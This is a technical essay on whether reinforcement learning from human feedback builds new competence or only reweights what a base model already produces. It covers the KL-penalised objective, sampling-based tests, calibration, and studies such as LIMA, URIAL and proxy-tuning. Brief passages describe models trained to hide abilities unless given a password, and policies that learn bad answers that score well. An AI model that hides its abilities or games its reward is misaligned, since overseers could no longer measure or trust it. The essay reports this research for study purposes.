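# Whether RLHF builds competence or only shapes behaviour, and what truth features in base models show

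## Base models, RLHF and the question in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and RLHF is one of the steps that turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about what that step contributes. Some think the base model already has the knowledge and abilities, and later training merely selects which of them appear in the output. Others think this kind of training, or at least more recent related methods, can give a model new abilities. The dispute bears on a second line of research, in which people look inside base models and find signals that separate true statements from false ones. If those signals are there from the start, an assistant may owe rather little of its factual knowledge to the training that made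 it an assistant.

### From continuing text to answering questions

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To generate text, a program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pretraining, the model is trained only to predict the next token, and the result is called a *base model*. Modern models are usually pretrained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more from web pages, books, code and documents, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). To predict such varied text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some arithmetic, as well as the habits of the people who wrote it, including their mistakes.

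Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how a base model and a finished assistant respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and 2009 being a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, the assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the right name, and their replies differ mostly in form.

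*Post-training* covers everything done to a model after the base stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which set the classic pattern. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those responses. The objective was still next-token prediction, but on a much narrower kind of text.

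To build the reward model, the team next had labelers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. It split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36) and trained another language model to give each response a single score, with the preferred response in each pair scoring higher. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first response, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model summarizes the somewhat noisy preferences of about forty people.

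Reinforcement learning begins only in the last step. The model, now called the *policy* (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy that moves far enough will learn to give bad answers that score well.

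The change from imitation to graded attempts matters for the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, points out that a model learning from its own attempts can stumble on a strategy no demonstrator showed it. Learning this way also limits the model, because it cannot be rewarded for a response it never produces.

Like RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own graded attempts, but it replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Lambert's team coined the name in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 popularised the method in 2025. According to Lambert, the main concern with RLHF is over-optimisation of a learned proxy, while RLVR has an exact reward but its gains are difficult to transfer to other tasks. Evidence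 about one of these methods therefore may not apply to another.

InstructGPT shows how hard it is to infer a model's competence from people's preference for its responses. Labelers preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Few people would conclude that the smaller model knew more, so the labelers must have preferred its responses for another reason, presumably that they did what the prompt asked.

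### The broken mirror

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 in four sizes on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model answered that you smash a mirror. The 6.7-billion-parameter model said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, said you would have seven years of bad luck.

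Lin and colleagues call an answer like the last one an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false statement that has high likelihood on the model's training text. The answer is still a good prediction of text, because people who write about broken mirrors often mention the bad luck. An assistant should instead say that the glass breaks and identify the bad luck as a superstition. What changes between the base model and the assistant?

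Ignorance is a poor explanation of the base model's answer, because a smaller and weaker model in the same family answered correctly. Lin and colleagues also wrote control questions by changing one to three words of the originals, and the larger models did better on these than the smaller ones. For example, the 175-billion-parameter model answered that broomsticks can be used for flying and mops for cleaning floors. It seems likely that the model had also learned the ordinary facts about broomsticks, and that the wording of the question led it to repeat folklore instead.

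Changing the prompt, with the same weights, could change the results substantially. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions. A prompt with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths raised this to 58.1%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to 12.5%. But the helpful prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and the benchmark counts that reply as true. Answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from the model declining to answer.

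Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although their smallest model did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart. InstructGPT's training also included SFT, so the gain cannot be attributed to RLHF alone. In *How RLHF actually works*, an earlier Interconnects post, Lambert points to a result in the same paper where the reinforcement learning step made invented facts more common than they had been after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether the model's statements were true because, they argued, nobody could infer its beliefs from outside.

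Later work examines the model's internal computation. Language models pass text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an *activation*, a list of often thousands of numbers, for every token position. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on statements whose truth they know, then test the probe on new statements. If it classifies those well, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, in a form that is easy to read. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Even an accurate probe does not show whether the model uses that information when it picks its next word.

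### Three senses of "can"

Someone who asks whether a base model can tell the truth about mirrors might mean whether it does so when sampled or on request, or whether it would do so after a small adaptation.

Sampling is the most generous test of competence. It draws many responses at random and counts a success if any one of them is right. If a single response is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. A model that is right once in a hundred tries has about a 72% chance of producing at least one right answer in 128 tries. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that no finite number of samples can show that p is zero, and that where there are few possible answers, a lucky guess looks like an ability. By this test, a base model that sometimes writes the fact and sometimes the superstition can do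 both, but someone else has to know which to keep.

Users care about competence on request. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines this formally as performance that, averaged over questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The largest GPT-3 fails this test on the mirror question. Its falsehoods had some of the robustness that the definition requires of an ability, since the scores barely changed when Lin and colleagues paraphrased their questions.

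Competence after a small adaptation means what a model can do once its prompt is changed or it is trained a little further. Drawing out an ability the model already has is called *elicitation*. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested elicitation on abilities they knew were present. They trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so that an ordinary request would miss them, and then tried to recover the abilities without the password. Fine-tuning generally worked and could even unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords, but it was less reliable without high-quality demonstrations.

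*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of an adaptation in bits, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model's weights. Prompts, training examples and weight changes all count as parts of such a program, so one can compare them directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so these lengths are upper bounds. The paper also doesn't define how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as small, which is sensible because a long enough program could contain the ability itself.

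The same training run can count as a gain or a loss in competence, depending on which of these senses is used. In the experiments behind *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt (competence on request) by about two points, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (competence by sampling) by about three. The gain is usually called *sharpening*, meaning that training moves probability onto good responses that the model could already produce.

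*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If reinforcement learning raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. The paper treats a problem as out of reach when this probability is below roughly 0.023, a bound derived from seeing no success in 128 samples, and as solvable when it is at least 0.125, so by those definitions the training has created an ability.

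An experimenter who allowed more attempts would disagree. At a success rate of 0.0024, the untrained model has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. By that measure, the model already had the ability, and training made success some seventy times more frequent. The model is the same in both descriptions. A user who can make only eight attempts still benefits from the training, which is a good reason not to dismiss the improvement as "mere" sharpening.

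### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its rival

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named one side of the dispute the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its best-known wording: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". They argue that the later training, which they call alignment, then teaches the model which formats to use with people. Their evidence was a model they fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

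Before the idea had this name, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described RLHF as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. That is suggestive, but a share of compute is a poor measure of what a model has learned, and the share has since grown. Lambert puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and expects post-training to keep growing.

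Others claim that this kind of training creates ability. Wang and colleagues defend this claim for RLVR, arguing that executing single steps reliably lets a model solve problems that it practically could not solve before. Lambert has partly moved towards this view. In the Interconnects post he saw RLHF as a kind of style transfer that adds no base capabilities. In the textbook he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, and he expects his own "elicitation theory", on which post-training extracts the base model's potential, to hold only for lighter recipes. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers changed little besides the post-training. This is strong evidence that post-training affects how competently a model answers when asked, but it doesn't show whether the better answers could already have been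 sampled from the base model.

Some of the disagreement comes from making claims about different things. Zhou and colleagues were describing the style of a chat assistant after a little SFT, while Wang and colleagues are describing chains of reasoning after RLVR, so they could both be right. Qu goes further and argues that the question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, it has to learn to do so. If it lacks those skills, it may need other training to acquire them first.

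Answering the question of what happens when you break a mirror doesn't take a long chain of steps, so it is a clean test of the remaining questions. If a base model can already produce the correct answer, that the glass shatters, what does each kind of training add? Before anyone has trained the model to prefer that answer to "seven years of bad luck", do its activations already distinguish the true answer from the false one? If they do, does that distinction necessarily determine what the model writes, or can the model still give the false answer?

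## What the RLHF objective can and cannot change

RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model. This objective has an exact solution, which is the best theoretical support for the idea that RLHF only selects among responses the model could already give. Real training departs from that solution in several ways, some of which could allow the model to gain new abilities.

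### The objective and its optimum

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. The starting model gives y with probability π₀(y | x), the policy gives it with probability π(y | x), and r(x, y) is the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the natural logarithm of a response's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. Developers choose the positive number β, which sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. In InstructGPT, π₀ was the SFT model, so it already included whatever the demonstrations had taught. RLVR often has the same objective, and *Unifying ICL,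 SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that only the source of the reward differs.

To find the best policy, divide by β and put both terms under one average:

J(π)/β = E[r/β − log(π/π₀)] = E[log(π₀ · exp(r/β) / π)]

The product π₀ · exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum over all responses Z(x), and divide by it:

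π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Putting π\* back into the objective gives J(π) = β · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π\*)]. The policy affects only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*. The best possible policy is therefore π\*, the starting model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In RLHF, this is evidence about what labelers like, which may differ from what is true.

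Suppose the prompt is the question about the broken mirror, β is 0.2, and the reward is 1 for saying that the glass breaks and 0 for anything else. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. If the starting model gives that answer 80% of the time, the odds rise from 4:1 to about 594:1. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting point.

| Right answer's starting probability | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.2 | Chance that 64 samples from the starting model include it |
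|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 60% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.64% |
| one in a million | 0.015% | 0.0064% |

The rare answer stays rare because the penalty for making it certain would exceed the reward, which is 1. Making a response certain when it starts at probability p incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p). That is about 0.04 for the answer that starts at 80% and about 2.8 for the one that starts at one in a million.

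A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the β at which 90% of responses would be right. It is 0.45 for a model that starts out right half the time and 0.23 for one that starts out right a tenth of the time. By the same formula, the answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a β of about 0.06. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with all its wrong responses removed. In theory, then, training can make any answer common unless its starting probability is exactly zero.

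The optimum also preserves the relative odds of responses with equal rewards. If the model writes one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, it will still do so afterwards. When rewards differ, the optimum can turn a fairly mild majority preference into a near-certainty. A one-point difference in InstructGPT's reward model means that labelers are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If the policy starts with even odds between two such responses and β is 0.2, the optimum gives the preferred one more than 99% of the time.

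Korbak and colleagues note that without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Some recent RLVR recipes drop the penalty. When every correct answer earns 1, a policy that always writes the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that varies among correct answers.

Even with the penalty, a real model may fail to reach the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy example of all 27 three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's third token can depend only on the second, so the policy cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it ends up with 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, while the filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six. At β = 0.1, the policy has 97% on one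 correct sequence.

In some experiments, RLVR lowers pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that ideal reweighting by a right-or-wrong reward never lowers this chance, whatever the value of k. A measured drop must therefore come from training that departs from the ideal, for example because the policy can't represent the optimum or because an update on one question damages performance on another. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces a different effect, the loss of variety among correct answers, partly to the objective itself. The optimum tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. If the starting model strongly favours one correct answer, the optimum does too.

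### Learning only from what it samples

The optimum is defined over every possible response, but a training algorithm can use only the few sampled from the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each question. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). The algorithm makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

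If all 64 responses in a group are wrong, they all have the average reward, so the rewards don't distinguish a promising failure from a bad one. Only the penalty still affects the policy, pulling it back towards the starting model. This happens to nearly every group when the right answer appears once in a million tries, and training would have to return to the same question about 15,600 times, on average, to see one success. But a single success can have a large effect. One right response among 63 wrong ones gets a score of about 7.9, against about −0.13 for each of the others, so the main difficulty is finding it.

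The KL penalty can make that difficulty worse. In a theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves useful variety when the base model is already capable, but can hinder learning when the base model is weak. A weak model has to change more to perform well, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from where it started.

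### Does it follow that reinforcement learning cannot create ability?

Wu and colleagues offer a theorem that comes close to showing that reinforcement learning can never give a model an ability it lacked. They define a model's *support* for a given prompt as the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Training cannot reward a response the model never produces, so the trained model's support lies inside the base model's. Therefore, as the number of attempts grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot end up above the base model's.

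The theorem is mathematically valid, but its premise almost never holds. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite string has a positive probability too, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. The exact theorem therefore rules out no output for an ordinary model, and *On the Limits of RLVR* claims only that the method "predominantly" preserves the support.

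To get a useful result, Wu and colleagues replace zero with a small threshold, such as one in ten thousand, and bound how much probability an update can give to responses below it. The bound depends on how far the policy has already moved, and it grows with the same factor of exp(1/β). With β at 0.2 and no added exploration, the bound rules something out only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00002, because above that it exceeds 1. Going from 80% to 99.8% on the mirror question produces a divergence of about 0.21. The bound therefore supports the cautious claim that very small updates leave rare answers rare, but we can conclude little from it about longer training.

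Rare successes are also hard to rule out by sampling. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.037%. With β at 0.2, a success rate of 0.037% would rise to about 5% at the optimum.

A more serious problem with the inference is that the theorem and the formula for π\* treat each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. So training on one problem changes how the model answers others, including ones for which it has never received a reward.

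A model that gets each step right 25% of the time would solve a ten-step version of Wang and colleagues' five-step problem about once in a million attempts (0.25¹⁰), too rarely for training on that problem to get started. But in 64 attempts at each length, it would solve a one-step problem about 16 times, a two-step problem about four times and a three-step problem about once, which gives it plenty to learn from. If training on these shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the ten-step problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even though it never produced a complete solution, or was rewarded for one, during training.

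This doesn't require an objective that permits larger changes. With β at 0.2, reweighting complete solutions to the ten-step problem would raise the success rate only to about 0.014%. Reweighting a single step raises that step's success rate from 25% to 98%, and ten steps at that rate all succeed about 82% of the time. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because training computes it on the training prompts, where the policy has moved only a moderate distance. On a long problem outside the training set, small changes to each step can add up to an enormous change.

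The example assumes that a step learned in a short problem carries over to a long one. Theoretical work gives some reason to expect this under favourable conditions. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses how a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, learns to solve multi-step problems. If the training problems range smoothly from easy to hard, the model progresses from each level of difficulty to the next. If there are large gaps in difficulty, learning stalls and may then improve abruptly. The paper notes that real hard problems can differ from easy ones in more than length, for instance by requiring rare skills that the easy ones don't.

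*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a stricter case, in which the model receives the links of two separate chains and must find the end of the chain containing a given starting point. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model follows the links one by one. According to the full title, this training works "only with the right data", which fits the idea that success on hard problems depends on what else is in the training set.

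Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the tasks on which RLVR did extend what a model could solve. One is composition, meaning that the model may have learned to coordinate partly reliable skills. The other is that it may have learned to put its answer in the form that the checking program accepts, in which case the model could already produce some of the "new" solutions, but in the wrong format.

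Facts are harder than skills to build from parts. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, 64 random guesses include the right day about 16% of the time, and a reward for the lucky guess could teach it that date. The new information comes from the checker and doesn't help with the next person's birthday. For the broken mirror, the model probably has the fact already, and reweighting is enough to make the model state it. The argument from the objective is strongest for isolated facts like these and weakest for long tasks whose parts a model can practise separately.

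### What an output probability means after training

The RLHF objective also changes how one should interpret the model's probabilities. During pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the answer to a type of question is A in 80% of cases and B in the rest, and the model can't tell the cases apart. It gets the lowest average loss by giving A a probability of 80%. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies in this way, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

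If we then train that model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answer A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.2. With β at 0.2, the difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of A by exp(3), or about 20, which raises its probability from 80% to 98.8%. If the model answers by sampling, its accuracy rises from 68% to about 79%. Its calibration becomes much worse, because A is still right in only 80% of cases. Accuracy rises in this example because the model gives the less likely answer less often, not because it has learned anything new about the questions.

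Early measurements are consistent with this. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models' uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, which Korbak and colleagues cite as a reason to care about the whole output distribution. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves.

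RLHF changes what a model's probabilities describe. A base model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and with a suitable prompt they can show how likely the model rates each answer to be correct. After RLHF, they describe what to say to get a high rating, so the probability that the model answers yes need not equal the probability that yes is right. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed in an online discussion with readers who took the GPT-4 report's calibration graph as a sign that RLHF teaches models to lie. He wrote that if a model assigns an 80% chance to A being the answer, he would want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", and would not want it to answer B in a fifth of its replies.

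One commenter thought Christiano had excused too much. Proper scoring rules give the highest expected reward for stating an honest probability. The commenter argued that if RLHF amounted to such a rule on factual questions, the two probabilities would coincide, and that it would probably be better if they did. Christiano agreed that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule, because a learned reward model makes poor quantitative trade-offs, but he considered this a separate issue from the graph. They both seem to be right. A simple reward for correct answers pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, as in the example with A and B, but developers could choose a different reward.

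Another commenter suggested that the model was exaggerating its confidence to win higher ratings. This misread the graph, which almost certainly showed the probabilities of answer tokens, not confidence expressed in words. A third accepted the explanation but asked why calibration after RLHF was much better for answers with probabilities of 10–40% than for those at 60–90%. A simple shift towards the model's best guess doesn't obviously explain this difference. The discussion left the question open, and sharpening may not be the whole explanation.

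Later comparisons complicate the contrast between calibrated base models and overconfident assistants. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Rewarding factual accuracy should not make answers depend on wording, so this sensitivity looks like a side effect of fitting the training prompts too closely.

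On mathematics, however, base models may already be poorly calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was above 0.3 for every base model tested, mostly because the models were overconfident, and RLVR made the overconfidence worse. The good calibration on multiple-choice questions does not seem to extend to answers that a model has to work out.

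Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a partial remedy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it also tends to be too high. Stated confidence can also depend on factors unrelated to whether the answer is true. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

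A poorly calibrated model can still tell which answers are likely to be right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3 models whose training had already ended with reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning left an average calibration error of 0.135, while supervised fine-tuning brought it down to 0.034. For tasks that required written solutions, the fine-tuning used the models' own reasoning, filtered to keep the correct answers. The filter supplied some new information about correctness, so the improvement doesn't prove that good calibration had survived reinforcement learning. However, the confidence scores after further reinforcement learning, though too high overall, still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a right answer having about an 81% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one.

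## How little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant

If post-training mostly reweights responses that a base model can already produce, a small intervention should be enough to turn one into an assistant. Researchers have tested this by seeing how little they can do to a base model and still get good answers. Much of the work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Most of it also relies on supervised fine-tuning or prompts, so it provides only indirect evidence about RLHF. If one of these simpler methods gets the same result as RLHF from the same base model, RLHF wasn't needed to create the ability.

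### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all written in the style of a helpful assistant. The set contained about 750,000 tokens.

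LIMA and five other models then each answered 300 new prompts, and crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with each of the other models' answers. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged half of them excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

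LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so LIMA may have won because LLaMA was the better base. The only rival also built on LLaMA was a version of Alpaca, which was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples and still did worse than LIMA. That comparison suggests that the quality of examples matters more than their number, but it doesn't show what RLHF would have added.

A smaller experiment on conversation is more persuasive. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had a single turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. A new version trained on the same examples plus 30 dialogues failed on only one of 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly teach a model to keep track of a conversation from scratch. LIMA therefore supports the view that base models already have a good deal of competence, which a small adaptation can bring out. It is weaker evidence that the adapted model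 will show that competence reliably, since Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often led to a poor answer.

### A prompt instead of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) changed no weights (a different Lin co-wrote TruthfulQA). They first compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the team gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Where the models differed most, the chat model's token was often a word of politeness, structure or caution, such as "Thank", "However" or "sorry". The models also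 differed less later in the answer.

In this method, the base model only has to continue an answer that the chat model has begun. The results therefore show that the base model usually continues a suitable opening as the chat model does, but not that it would have produced that opening itself. The percentages also give every token equal weight, although a single token can determine whether an answer is right.

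In their next experiment, the team used a fixed prompt, which they called URIAL, to supply the opening. The 1,011-token prompt contains general instructions and three example questions with answers. The example answers address the question, make their points in order and end with a short summary. Other OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

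| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The Llama 2 rows compare a prompt with RLHF on the same base model, which LIMA's experiment did not do. At 70 billion parameters, the prompt did slightly better. Fine-tuning may even have made Mistral lose some knowledge. With URIAL, the base model correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not. However, Lin and colleagues thought training might still be necessary for mathematics, coding and interactive agents.

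A follow-up paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), found larger gaps on MT-Bench, which scores models from 1 to 10 on two-turn conversations. Llama 2 70B with URIAL still nearly matched its chat version, at 7.11 against 7.20. But Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 against 8.74, and the GPT-4 base model scored 6.50 against 8.99 for GPT-4. Much of the gap came from follow-up questions, with the GPT-4 base model dropping from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second. This was partly a fault of the prompt, because URIAL's examples had only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the 7.73 of its tuned version.

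They also found that URIAL's examples mattered less than had been thought. On first turns, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL, as long as it always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Random sampling lowered the base model's scores, while the tuned model did about equally well under every setting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adjusts the distribution so that even random draws give good text, which fits the sharpening described in earlier sections. The results also mean that a base model can follow many single instructions, and that poorly chosen sampling settings can hide this ability.

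### Small models steering large ones

If post-training mostly teaches a manner of answering, a small model should be able to learn that manner and pass it on to a larger one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested this by running three models side by side: a large base model, a small base model and a tuned version of the small one. Each gives every candidate token a raw score s, the input to softmax. Proxy-tuning changes the large model's scores as follows:

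s = s(large base) + s(small tuned) − s(small base)

Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, so each token's probability under the large model changes by the same factor as it did when the small model was tuned. Suppose the large model gives "seven years of bad luck" three times the probability of "the glass breaks", and treat each answer as one token. The small base model gives bad luck twice the probability of the glass breaking, and its tuned version gives the glass breaking four times the probability of bad luck. Tuning therefore moved the small model's odds on the glass breaking from 1:2 to 4:1, a factor of 8. The same factor moves the large model's odds from 1:3 to 8:3, which raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to about 73%. This is the reweighting from the previous section, with the small model's change in probabilities in place of the reward.

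Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version to steer the larger Llama 2 base models. Across five measures of instruction following, mathematics, toxicity and truthfulness, this closed on average 91% of the gap between base and chat at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion. The averages hide a large difference between tasks:

| Llama 2 70B | Base | Steered by the 7B pair | Chat version |
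|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses to open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| True answers on TruthfulQA | 60.0% | 92.3% | 85.8% |

Steering closed nearly all of the gap in instruction following but only about 53% of the gap in mathematics. On TruthfulQA, the steered model gave more true answers than the chat model. In the earlier GPT-3 experiment, a helpful prompt had raised truthfulness mainly by getting the model to decline to answer. Steering didn't work that way, since the steered model's answers were informative 92.8% of the time, about as often as the base model's. The large model must already have given the true answers a fair amount of probability, because the small pair only adjusted the scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that training the large model directly may have damaged some of its knowledge.

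*Nudging* (2024), a related method, intervenes less often. The large base model writes by itself until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold. A small tuned model then supplies the next word, and the base model resumes.

The transfer worked less well for programming. Liu and colleagues steered the larger models with a 7B model that Meta had trained further on code, and the results were usually no better than the small code model's own. On one of the two tests, the steered 70B model solved 50.6% of problems within ten attempts, against 53.6% for the small code model alone and 67.6% for a 70B model that had itself trained on code. This method apparently cannot fully transfer what a model gains from long training on a new body of text. All these results concern competence after an adaptation, and the adaptation isn't tiny, because the small tuned model has to run whenever the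 large one does.

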